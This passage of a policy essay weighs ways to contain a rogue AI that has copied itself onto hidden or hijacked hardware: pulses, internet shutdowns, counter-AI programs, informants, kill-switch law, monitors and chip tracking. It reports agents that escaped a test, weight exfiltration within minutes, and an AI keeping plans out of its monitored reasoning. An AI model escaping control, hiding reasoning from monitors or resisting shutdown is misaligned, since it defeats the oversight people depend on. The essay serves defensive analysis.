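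Even that many detonations might not destroy the chips. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and Vermeer notes that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse would be more likely to disable the power grid, which would stop many running copies but also cripple hospitals, water supplies and the people trying to fight the AI. An unplugged disk has no long cable to collect the energy, so weights stored on it could easily survive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that the method may not be viable, and his estimates support him, because the detonations might not suppress the AI and would do nearly as much harm as a nuclear war.

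#### Shutting down the internet

Cutting connections would stop an AI from copying itself to new places and coordinating the copies it already had. Vermeer examined three ways to do it:

- **Disrupt the routing system,** through which networks tell each other where to send traffic. The United States would need control of nearly all the large companies that carry traffic between networks, and most of these are probably based abroad.
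- **Disable the domain name system,** which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, as stored records expired. But an AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses.
- **Disconnect the physical links.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible on any useful timescale.

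Disabling the domain name system would hinder people more than a capable AI, though it looks like the easiest target politically. Cutting physical connections would be more useful against an AI that had split a large model across distant machines, because slower connections would slow every word it produced. It would have little effect on hundreds of copies running inside one data center, which could keep working on anything that did not require outside contact.

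Vermeer acknowledges that a shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it by other means, without the internet to help them coordinate. A shutdown is also less useful if it comes late. If a transfer takes 14 minutes, disconnecting a suspect data center early could keep many copies from leaving, but cutting the world's connections a week later would leave the earlier copies in place.

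#### Counter-AI software

Vermeer's third measure is to release other programs against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power to deny it to the AI. Another kind, a hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it. Only the hunter/killer is meant to eradicate the rogue AI, and it could in principle do so without destroying hardware.

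Both kinds of program would have to break into machines and withstand a capable opponent. A program independent enough to do that might also escape human control. Vermeer sees one advantage for the defenders, who could give their program whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal. He considers this approach more likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative.

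Clark is more skeptical in *Import AI 436*. He thinks such programs would need to be so capable that they would depend on people already having a superintelligent AI on their side, which assumes away much of the problem. His objection is strong for the very capable AI in Vermeer's scenario but weaker for small models on television boxes, where ordinary security updates and malware removal might help a lot.

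Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, starting with counter-AI software, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and using the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. The order makes sense because the software needs a network to reach infected machines. But the rogue AI could use the same network to keep copying itself while the software hunts for it.

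## Dependence on people who can inform or switch off

Missiles, electromagnetic pulses and hunter/killer programs attack a rogue AI from outside. But most hardware also depends on people who sold the chips, own the building or supply the electricity, and some of them could report the AI or switch it off. Al-Qaeda depended on people in a different way, because its camps existed to train them.

### What the fighters took home

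The 9/11 Commission cites an estimate that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained between 1996 and September 2001, or roughly 150 to 300 a month. At a steady rate, about 4,000 to 8,000 would have trained by August 1998, and they would have kept their skills even if the missiles had closed every camp for good. The true number by then was probably lower, because bin Laden spent his first year and a half in Afghanistan rebuilding his organization.

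Training can stay useful for years. In 1993 al-Qaeda sent some operatives, including several involved with its cell in Kenya, to camps in Lebanon run by Hezbollah, a Shia militant group. There they began to learn truck bombing tactics, almost five years before the attack on the US embassy in Nairobi. But skills fade without practice, and most trainees of the Afghan camps never joined al-Qaeda, so counting trained men overstates the danger.

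### Jamal al-Fadl

Al-Qaeda's dependence on people also made it vulnerable, because people could inform on it. Jamal al-Fadl, who was born in Sudan, had sworn loyalty to bin Laden and worked as one of his business agents. Bin Laden discovered that al-Fadl had skimmed about $110,000 and asked for the money back. Al-Fadl earned $500 a month, so repaying it would have taken his entire salary for 18 years. He also resented that some of the Egyptians in al-Qaeda earned $1,200 a month.

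A few months after bin Laden left Sudan in May 1996, al-Fadl walked into an American embassy in Africa. He later testified that he stood in the visa line and told the clerk he had information (Associated Press, *Terrorist says he warned US*, News On 6, 2001). The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that he warned of possible attacks inside the United States, on the US Army abroad and on an embassy.

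The 9/11 Commission called his information a major breakthrough. The CIA had regarded bin Laden mainly as a financier, but by 1997 officers in its bin Laden unit knew that al-Qaeda had a military committee planning attacks on American interests worldwide and was trying to obtain nuclear material, none of which photographs of camps could have shown.

But al-Fadl could not say when or where an attack would come, and al-Qaeda bombed two embassies in 1998 despite his warning. His motives were also open to question. At the trial of four men accused of the bombings, a defense lawyer said al-Fadl was so desperate after the theft that he would tell any government anything in return for help, according to USINFO (2001). Al-Fadl admitted that he had first traveled to five other countries to raise money against Sudan's ruling party. But a second informant, who walked into a different embassy, corroborated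 his account. This made his account much stronger evidence than the VX report, which two groups of officials had each mistaken for independent confirmation.

Financial pressure on al-Qaeda seems to have helped produce informants. International pressure on Sudan had weakened its currency and left some of bin Laden's companies short of cash. The al-Qaeda member L'Houssaine Kherchtou testified that he broke with bin Laden after being refused money for a caesarean his wife needed. Al-Fadl also complained about pay, though his theft makes his case less clear.

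Fear affected the organization too. In August 1997 the Kenya cell panicked when a newspaper reported that al-Qaeda's former finance chief had surrendered to the Saudi government. At about the same time, its members learned that American and Kenyan agents had searched their manager's home and were tapping his telephone. The manager's successor faxed a warning that the members in East Africa were in "grave danger." The 9/11 Commission thought that such disruptions might partly explain why the bombing took so long. Al-Qaeda's leaders left Kandahar for the countryside before the bombs went off because they expected the United States to retaliate, even though they claimed to desire death.

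Copies of a rogue AI earn no salary and have no families to support. Nobody knows whether one copy would inform on the others, or whether a threat would make it hide. For now, investigators can expect more help from the people around the hardware than from the copies.

### The people around hidden hardware

An AI's hardware depends on a chain of sellers and suppliers, but not all of them could notice anything suspicious. The table shows what each is likely to know about the three forms of hidden compute.

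| Who | Large data center | Small undeclared site | Rented or hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Know the buyer, because the orders are large | May know only a reseller or a shell company | Sold the chips to a lawful owner |
| Builders and landlords | Know the building well | May have rented out a room and never returned | Have no connection with the AI |
| Electricity suppliers | Negotiated a supply of many megawatts | Have an ordinary commercial customer | Notice little or nothing |
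| Technicians | Work there every day | May visit a few times a year | Work for the lawful owner, if there are any |
| Cloud companies | May run the site and hold its account records | Play no part | Hold records of rented machines only |
| Payment firms | Handle the AI's payments if it rents space | Handle the rent and power bills | Handle rental fees, unless the AI pays in cryptocurrency |

A large data center still depends on almost the whole chain of people, but they know about the building and not about the AI. A technician who replaces a faulty chip cannot tell whose program was running on it. If the AI is a paying customer, a few employees in the cloud company's billing and security departments are the most likely to notice.

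A small site has fewer people around it, though each may have better reason to be suspicious. An electrician who wires a warehouse room for 100 kilowatts can see the racks of chips, but he may believe he is working for an ordinary start-up. If the computing runs on hijacked machines, the only people to question may be thousands of owners who have noticed nothing.

A secret is much more likely to come out when many people share it. If each person had a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of it coming out that year would be 98 percent for 200 people, 18 percent for ten and 4 percent for two. Assuming independence is optimistic about detection, because a government could silence nearly all its employees at once by threatening them.

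Proposals for enforcing agreements on AI rely on informants of this kind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what a country does with its AI chips. Three of them rely on people:

- **Whistleblower programs** would encourage and protect employees who report violations confidentially. Their success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.
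- **Interviews with staff** might expose inconsistencies in a false account. They fail if the accomplices lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could also abuse them.
- **National intelligence agencies** could recruit informants and intercept messages without the other country's consent. Third parties would find it harder to check their claims.

Baker and colleagues think these three methods could be ready sooner than devices attached to chips because they need no new technology, but they are unsure how well any of them would work. Their proposal covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it offers little guidance on a container with 100 chips.

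The proposal also assumes that the people with useful information are accomplices. A technician whom a rogue AI had deceived would have no reason to lie, so interviewing him could work better than interviewing a state's own employees. But he would also have no reason to come forward, so investigators would have to find him first.

### How long chips run untended

The failure rates that companies report suggest that AI chips break down too rarely for a hidden site to need frequent visits from technicians.

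The interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, described earlier, amount to about one per chip every 5.8 years. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a paper on a cluster of 504 chips, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, or one per chip every 5.7 years. The two rates are so close that the estimate may be based on Meta's data rather than independent of it. At this rate, a 10,000-chip data center would have a failure about every five hours, but a container with 100 chips would have one only every three weeks.

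Many failures do not need a technician. In 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, 22.7 percent of failures ended when the operators restarted the job on the same hardware, according to *Leto* (2026). In a separate study of 256 chips, the share was 73 percent. An AI could do such a restart itself. If every remaining failure permanently disabled a chip, Meta's interruption rate would mean losing about 5 to 13 percent of the chips each year. That estimate is probably too high for Meta's hardware, because some of the interruptions were unrelated to chips.

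Other companies report higher rates. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. It is unclear whether IBM counted chips or whole servers, which matters because a server with eight chips fails more often than a single chip. The table shows how each rate would affect a container with 100 chips without repairs. As in the earlier examples, each running copy needs 16 chips.

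| Chips lost | Working after one year | Running copies | Working after two years | Running copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 95 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| 13% a year | 87 | 5 | 76 | 4 |
| 2% a month | 78 | 4 | 62 | 3 |
| 5% a month | 54 | 3 | 29 | 1 |

Even at the worst of these rates, the container would run half of its original six copies after a year. This estimate favors the AI because it assumes that any 16 working chips can be combined and leaves out faults in shared equipment. A failed cooling pump or a tripped circuit breaker could stop every chip at once, and an AI without hands could not fix either. Microsoft's underwater capsule ran for two years with almost no failures, but it held ordinary servers in an enclosure designed to work without repairs.

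Technicians seem to matter most while a site is new. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose daily failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent after engineers fixed recurring faults and removed machines that had failed before. At the original rate, almost half of the hardware would have failed at least once within a month, compared with about 3 percent at the lower rate. The lower figure is in line with IBM's. An AI that took over an established data center would benefit from work its owner had already done, but one that had a new site built would need skilled people there at the start, when it would also be most exposed to informants.

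### An AI without human maintainers

Vermeer assumes that the most dangerous kind of rogue AI could survive and function without human maintainers. Whether that is plausible depends on how long the AI has to survive.

The AI might be able to keep running for a few months with only working hardware and uninterrupted power. To run for several years, it would also need capable robots or willing people to replace failed parts. To run indefinitely without human help, it would need machines to run power stations, deliver fuel and manufacture new chips as well, and no such automated supply chain exists.

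While the economy functions, however, a rogue AI could depend on people, none of whom would need to know what it is. The power company will supply a warehouse as long as someone pays the bill, and a contractor will change a pump. This is much easier to arrange than an army of robots, but the people the AI relies on could learn the truth and stop providing these services.

### Cutting power and suspending accounts

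A supplier that learns a customer is a rogue AI can stop serving it. Al-Qaeda's camps needed no power line, and no company could close them by suspending an account. Sudan's government did something comparable to suspending an account when it canceled the registration of bin Laden's main companies. The Taliban could have done the same in Afghanistan, but they protected him.

Suspending an account is far more precise than a missile strike. In the earlier example of an AI that rents 200 of a data center's 20,000 chips, a cloud company could stop those 200 and leave its other customers alone. It could also save the disks and network records that a bomb might destroy. If it made a mistake, it could restore the account the same day. Because a mistake would do so little harm, the company could reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a government would need to bomb the data center.

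Cutting the power to a building is less precise because it stops every customer's work, though it usually does no lasting damage. It may also be slow, because large data centers have backup generators, and someone would have to turn those off too or wait for the fuel to run out. A small site without a generator is easier to disconnect.

An electric utility can do little about hijacked home computers without cutting off power to their owners' homes. Internet providers could disconnect infected customers, and the owners could erase the program, but either remedy would have to reach thousands of machines.

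All of this requires someone who knows about the AI, is willing to act and controls the machine. The remedy is therefore weakest against accomplices and in countries whose governments refuse to cooperate. Even a suspension that works perfectly stops only one company's copies.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their own systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, after the attack on Hugging Face.

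The companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it and suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The grounds would include an AI that interferes with an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, or gains access to its own weights without permission. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage would also qualify. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. A company could ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime.

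Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each company would carry out the government's order itself, and that officials would get no direct access to the company's servers. An order could also require less than a full shutdown, such as reducing a model's computing power.

Supporters of the kill switch bill argue that the government now has to improvise. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) calls this an awkward use of an export law. The episode suggests that the government can already get a model switched off when the company running it complies.

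The bill would do little about hidden compute. It covers models that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. That almost certainly leaves out the small, freely available model that copied itself from country to country in Palisade's test. And if a covered model escaped to someone else's hardware, shutting down all of the developer's own servers would not stop the escaped copy.

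An order would be most useful while the AI was still on the company's machines. The clause about an AI gaining access to its own weights could allow the government to act then, but the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and a trillion-parameter model can be transferred off the machines in 14 minutes. The company would also have to preserve the weights after a shutdown, which makes sense for investigators but means the order would suppress the AI without eradicating it.

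The bill also might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill exempts structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines one kind of exempt test, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. That argument would not address the fact that the model was unreleased.

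Another objection is that the switch itself could do harm. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. A mistaken or malicious shutdown could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. Under the bill, the department must consider that risk and whether to require backup systems, but a backup helps only if it works without the model that was shut down.

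In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the end of the year. Its prospects looked poor in September, when President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

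### OpenAI's emergency shutdown system

Some companies are building shutdown systems without waiting for a law. OpenAI revised its procedures after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor reads the reasoning that OpenAI's agents write as they work and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually happen without human involvement.

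The rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor. In June and July, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but let the test continue or restarted it. Under the new rule, an alarm that nobody can explain would stop the work. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI was judging its own system and already knew what the agents had done, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch a different attack. Thirty minutes is also long enough to transfer out a copy of a large model.

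Monitors can miss many attacks. When Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, it missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. An AI that knew about the monitor might also keep its plans out of its written reasoning. Axios also objects that a powerful AI runs on many computers and has "no single plug to pull." Inside one company, this is mainly a problem of keeping good records, since the company owns all the computers. It is much harder to solve once the AI has reached other people's machines.

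A switch built into the chips could disable those machines. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed chips that would run only with a valid authorization. If the authorization had to be renewed regularly, the chips at a hidden site could stop working without anyone having to find the site. The institute acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against tampering, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in every such chip. Chips already sold without it would keep running.

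## What destruction costs and how fast each target is rebuilt

If nobody can switch off a rogue AI's chips, a government may consider destroying them. The fourth premise of the argument from Afghanistan is that destroying a base sets the threat back for a long time. Al-Qaeda's camps fit that premise badly. They were little more than huts, walls and rope ladders, and fighters kept training in Afghanistan after the missile strikes of August 1998. A large data center costs billions of dollars and takes years to replace, but a rogue AI may not need to wait for the replacement.

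### The price of a site

AI data centers cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, counting servers and buildings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that Amazon and the AI company Anthropic use, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $38 billion.

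At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the same rate comes to $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The table applies that rate to the four facility sizes discussed earlier. The last column shows how many cruise missiles, at an assumed $2 million each, would cost as much as the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Approximate cost | Missiles for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | $5 billion | 2,500 |
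| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $500 million | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | $50 million | 25 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | $5 million | 2 or 3 |

These figures are rough, since newer chips do more computing per kilowatt and the operator of a small site could buy used ones. But the rows differ so much that the pattern would hold even if the figures were far off. An attacker can destroy a large data center for a tiny fraction of its price, especially with drones, which cost far less than cruise missiles. A container of chips is closer to an Afghan camp, because a small salvo of missiles could cost more than everything it hit.

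Small sites are also quicker to replace. Most large data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Vertiv sells a prefabricated data center that fits in a container. A buyer who already has chips therefore mainly needs a place to put it and enough electricity.

The price of a site matters less if the AI did not pay for it. Suppose again that a rogue AI rents 200 of the 20,000 chips in a data center. If each chip costs $50,000, a missile strike would destroy $1 billion of someone else's property to deny the AI $10 million worth of hardware. The AI would lose only the rent it had paid.

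### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states. Some of the drones hit data centers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, Reuters described this as the first time military action had disrupted a major US technology company's data center. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

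The first strike hit the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on the afternoon of March 1, local time. In its public incident log, AWS (2026) wrote that objects had hit a data center and caused sparks and a fire. The fire department then shut off the power supply and the backup generators. About 17 hours after the first fault, AWS began investigating failures in another part of its UAE network and in Bahrain, within minutes of each other. It later said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

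#### What the drones damaged

The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The Czech news portal Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* gives details from an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. In the worst-hit building, 14 server racks were out of operation, another five were affected, and the cooling had failed. A second building had an indirect hit and a smaller fire.

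Nineteen racks are a small part of a large data center, which suggests that the site stayed offline more because it lost power, cooling and a safe building than because machines were destroyed. The evidence is thin because the account is secondhand, the document may give an early count, and it differs from AWS's public statement that drones directly struck two UAE facilities.

#### Why the backup system failed

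AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three zones. The zones are physically separate but lie within 100 kilometers of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work.

AWS's main storage service, which is designed to survive the complete loss of one zone, carried on normally after the first strike. When a second of the three UAE zones failed, customers had trouble storing and retrieving data. The Bahrain region stayed usable after one zone was damaged in March but became unavailable after a second was disrupted in April.

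An attacker who wants to disable a service of this kind therefore has to hit several sites close together in time. Otherwise the first strike serves as a warning. After the March damage, AWS began urging its Bahrain customers to move their work abroad, and most did before the second zone failed.

#### How long the sites stayed down

AWS's early forecasts were far too optimistic. It expected recovery to take several hours on March 1, at least a day on March 2, and several months on April 30. On September 15 it announced that it could not restore access to data held only in one of the UAE zones, or to data held only in Bahrain. It was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. In mid-November, more than eight months after the strikes, it still listed both regions as disrupted.

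By September, more than 130 computing services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and only five in each country were working again, according to The Wall Street Journal.

The eight-month figure reflects wartime conditions and doesn't show how long repairs would take in peacetime. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted the region again in late March. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made it harder to bring heavy equipment into the Gulf. A data center struck only once might reopen sooner. But AI data centers are generally much larger than the cloud facilities Iran hit, so they could take longer to repair.

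#### How customers moved their work

The buildings were out of use for months, but some of the services they hosted resumed elsewhere within a day. Centrum.cz reports that Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored. Amazon said that many of its Bahrain customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. The UAE is generally strict about keeping domestic companies' data in the country, but it let some organizations move theirs abroad.

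Customers who had kept no copy of their data outside Bahrain did much worse, because they could not recover it. In a notice titled *Impaired Cluster Operations*, the database company MongoDB told customers that they could not move their Bahrain databases to another region or restore them from backups in Bahrain.

A rogue AI's survival would likewise depend on whether it had a copy elsewhere. If its only weights were in the Bahrain data centers, the attacks might have destroyed it or left it on disks that nobody could reach. If it had sent a copy abroad beforehand, it would have lost only the chips it was using when both regions went down. Its work would also be simpler to move than a bank's, since a bank has to preserve every customer's records and satisfy its regulators.

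Other hardware was certainly available. At the time of the strikes, AWS had 39 regions with at least three zones each, or at least 117 zones in total. By April the war had disabled four zones, two in each country, which is between 3 and 4 percent of that minimum.

#### What happened to construction in the Gulf

The strikes did not stop companies from building in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects had generally continued, despite higher insurance costs and some delays. Oracle added a couple of new data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia within about six months, an executive said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026).

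Some companies hesitated. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had still not signed a lease. Doug Madory, a network analyst, told The Wall Street Journal that data centers were like ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." The record so far only partly supports him, though a company that has already started building has more reason to continue than one that has not yet committed money.

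The strikes also encouraged builders to make future targets harder to hit. UAE officials have discussed putting data centers underground and spreading the planned complex across the country. Oracle is reluctant to reveal where all its new Gulf sites are because of the danger of attack. Sandia analysts similarly worried that the 1998 missile strikes might drive bin Laden to better-protected bases. A government that strikes data centers to deny them to a rogue AI could likewise cause lawful companies to disperse and hide their hardware, making later searches harder.

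### A model of strikes on a country's computing power

Iran disabled a few sites belonging to one company. In a quantitative model from 2026, the United States or China launches a much larger attack to delay the other's progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The model estimates how many years the attack would add before the defender could train such a system.

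#### Inputs

The model starts from the amount of "effective compute" the defender needs to train the system. Effective compute is the number of calculations the chips perform, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. If researchers find a method that needs half as many calculations for the same result, the effective compute of the same chips doubles.

The model then combines three forecasts. The first projects how fast the world's computing power will grow. The second, based on Epoch AI's data, divides that computing power between countries and among their data centers. China's share starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of an attack, as the United States restricts exports, smuggling and remote access. The third projects improvements in training methods, which also depend on computing power because researchers use chips to run experiments.

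The model simulates an attack by removing computing power from the forecast and recalculating when the defender reaches the target. The user can set the share destroyed, whether the attack also hits chip factories, and whether it is a single attack or a continuing campaign.

#### Why destroying 90 percent has little lasting effect

Even destroying 90 percent of a country's computing power would have very little effect on the development timeline if the chip factories survived, because the country would soon add enough new hardware to make the old hardware a small part of the total.

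A simplified example shows why. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and is on track to double that total every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but chip deliveries continue as planned. The last column shows how far behind its original schedule the country is.

| Years after the attack | Without the attack | With the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
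| 2 | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

The country never recovers the 90 lost units, but they matter less each year. If the attacker also destroyed 90 percent of every new delivery, the country would have 20 units after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three. It would stay 3.3 years behind for as long as the campaign lasted.

#### Larger attacks and the defender's response

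In the model, attacking the factories that make and package advanced chips produces a maximum delay almost ten times as long as attacking data centers alone. Only a handful of these factories exist, and losing them would probably eliminate more than 90 percent of new chip supply for years. But the attack has to come early, because by the time the defender is close to superintelligence, it has already installed most of the chips it needs.

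Attacking data centers and factories together remains effective for longer, because the defender then depends more on new chips and can no longer get them. The longest delays occur in the largest scenario, in which the attacker first destroys 90 percent of the country's computing power and then 90 percent of whatever comes online each month.

The defender can recover much of the loss by taking over the surviving chips and giving them to its leading AI company. In the model, the government gives the company 90 percent of them, which nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. For example, if the company had 20 of the country's 100 units before an attack destroyed half of the total, it would then have 45 of the remaining 50, more than twice as many as before.

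Overall, attacks on computing power would delay a determined country by an estimated one to five years. No scenario with an attack in the final year before superintelligence produced a delay of more than three years. Even these delays would require the attacker to hit several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the defender keeps building on its original schedule. Attacks would probably scare off private investors, and the government might not replace their money. Construction in the Gulf largely continued after the attacks on AWS, which mildly supports the assumption, but those attacks were tiny compared with the loss of 90 percent of a country's chips. The model also relies on uncertain forecasts of AI progress, so the range of one to five years is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

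### Which assumptions carry over to a rogue AI

The model's most useful result for the rogue case is that the effect of a single attack fades as new chips arrive. As lawful owners install more hardware, a rogue AI has more machines to rent or hijack. A government that wanted lasting denial would have to keep attacking or find another way to keep the AI off the new machines.

Most of the model's other assumptions fit a rogue AI poorly. The model measures the time needed to train a new system, but a rogue AI that has its weights needs only enough chips to run. Destroying 90 percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's data would leave about 2 million. If those were comparable to H100s, a rogue AI could run 625 copies of the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier on 10,000 of them, about 0.5 percent of the remaining chips. An attack large enough to wreck the world's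 AI industry might therefore still leave a rogue AI enough chips to operate.

A state can also recover by raising taxes, ordering chips and taking over private data centers. A rogue AI can do none of this openly, and the owners of the surviving machines would have good reason to search them for intruders. With so few chips left, renting them would become very expensive, so an AI that paid for its hardware might recover more slowly than a state. An AI that hijacked machines would avoid this cost and could recover within days.

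The model fits a rogue AI better if the AI is trying to train a more capable successor. It would then need thousands of chips working together for months, and an attack on the few sites that could provide them might delay it considerably. But the one-to-five-year estimate still would not apply directly, because it assumes a country with its own industry and budget.

There is also no equivalent model for small sites. If a government destroyed a container, the delay would depend on whether the AI had a second one ready, how much money it had, and whether anyone would sell it more chips.

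### Tracking chips from the factory

Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers, so governments could try to control the chips before a rogue AI gets them. Governments had no comparable option against the Afghan camps, because huts, rope and rifles were available from too many suppliers.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated at each stage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, which no other company can do at a similar scale. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

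Inspectors could register each chip when it leaves the factory, then track it through testing and packaging to a supervised data center. Exporters would need special permission to send chips anywhere else. Governments would halt production at any factory whose output inspectors could not track. As a last resort, they could halt production everywhere, which would have an effect on supply similar to that of destroying the factories.

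#### Why tracking works better than searching

Someone searching for a hidden container has to pick it out from millions of ordinary buildings, and almost every alarm will be false. An inspector with a complete register has a list of where each chip should be. If 100 are missing, the inspector knows there is a problem, even without knowing where they went.

Tracking can in principle work even for small quantities of chips, because inspectors record each chip separately. A facility with 100 chips is much harder to see from above than one with 10,000, but each chip is just as easy to register. Tracking does become somewhat less effective as the number of chips a rogue AI needs falls, because stealing 100 chips from a shipment is easier than stealing 10,000.

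A secret factory could evade the system, but Koopmanschap and Barten think one for the most advanced chips is infeasible at present because it would be too large and complex. Secret factories will become more practical if simpler chips become good enough, but they would probably still be larger and easier to find than the data centers that used their chips.

Governments already control some chip sales, though for reasons unrelated to rogue AI. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) describes a US rule from July that lets two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced American chips without an export license until April 6, 2027. Almost all of their access depends on Nvidia, and chips from its American rivals AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals. The US government could therefore cut off their supply by changing the rules, but it would find it much harder to retrieve chips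 they had already installed.

#### Chips that tracking would miss

Tracking chips would help most against small undeclared sites, because their operators have to acquire chips. It would do little about rented or hijacked machines, since a rogue AI could run on chips that are still at their registered location. Preventing this would require checks on how people use the chips as well as where the chips are. The register would also leave out consumer graphics cards unless governments added them, and a small model can run on a good gaming card.

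It also would not find chips that had already disappeared. Koopmanschap and Barten leave roughly one million chips unaccounted for. If all of them were comparable to H100s and in the wrong hands, they could run 62,500 copies of the trillion-parameter model, at 16 chips per copy. This is an extreme upper bound, because most of the chips probably belong to ordinary companies.

A reseller can legally buy registered chips, report that they are in one country and smuggle them to another. A register would catch this only if someone rechecked the chips' locations. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade.

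Even a small leak could supply many small sites. If manufacturers sold another 20 million chips and inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, 20,000 would be missing, enough to fill 200 containers. Inspectors would also need access to every country that makes suitable chips. Without China's cooperation, they could not register chips made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

Even if chip production stopped, existing chips would keep working for years. At the loss rates of 5 to 13 percent a year estimated from Meta's training run, it would take 5 to 14 years for half the chips at an unrepaired site to fail.

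## What the target is worth to the government that hosts it

Inspectors can register and recheck chips only in countries that let them in. If a country refuses, the argument from Afghanistan relies on its fifth premise, that the striking state can compel or bypass the host government without intolerable consequences. In August 1998 the United States bypassed the Taliban, who could do little to stop the missiles or hit back. A government that hosts a large data center may have an air force, powerful allies or nuclear weapons, but it may also be much more willing to help than the Taliban were.

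### Four kinds of host

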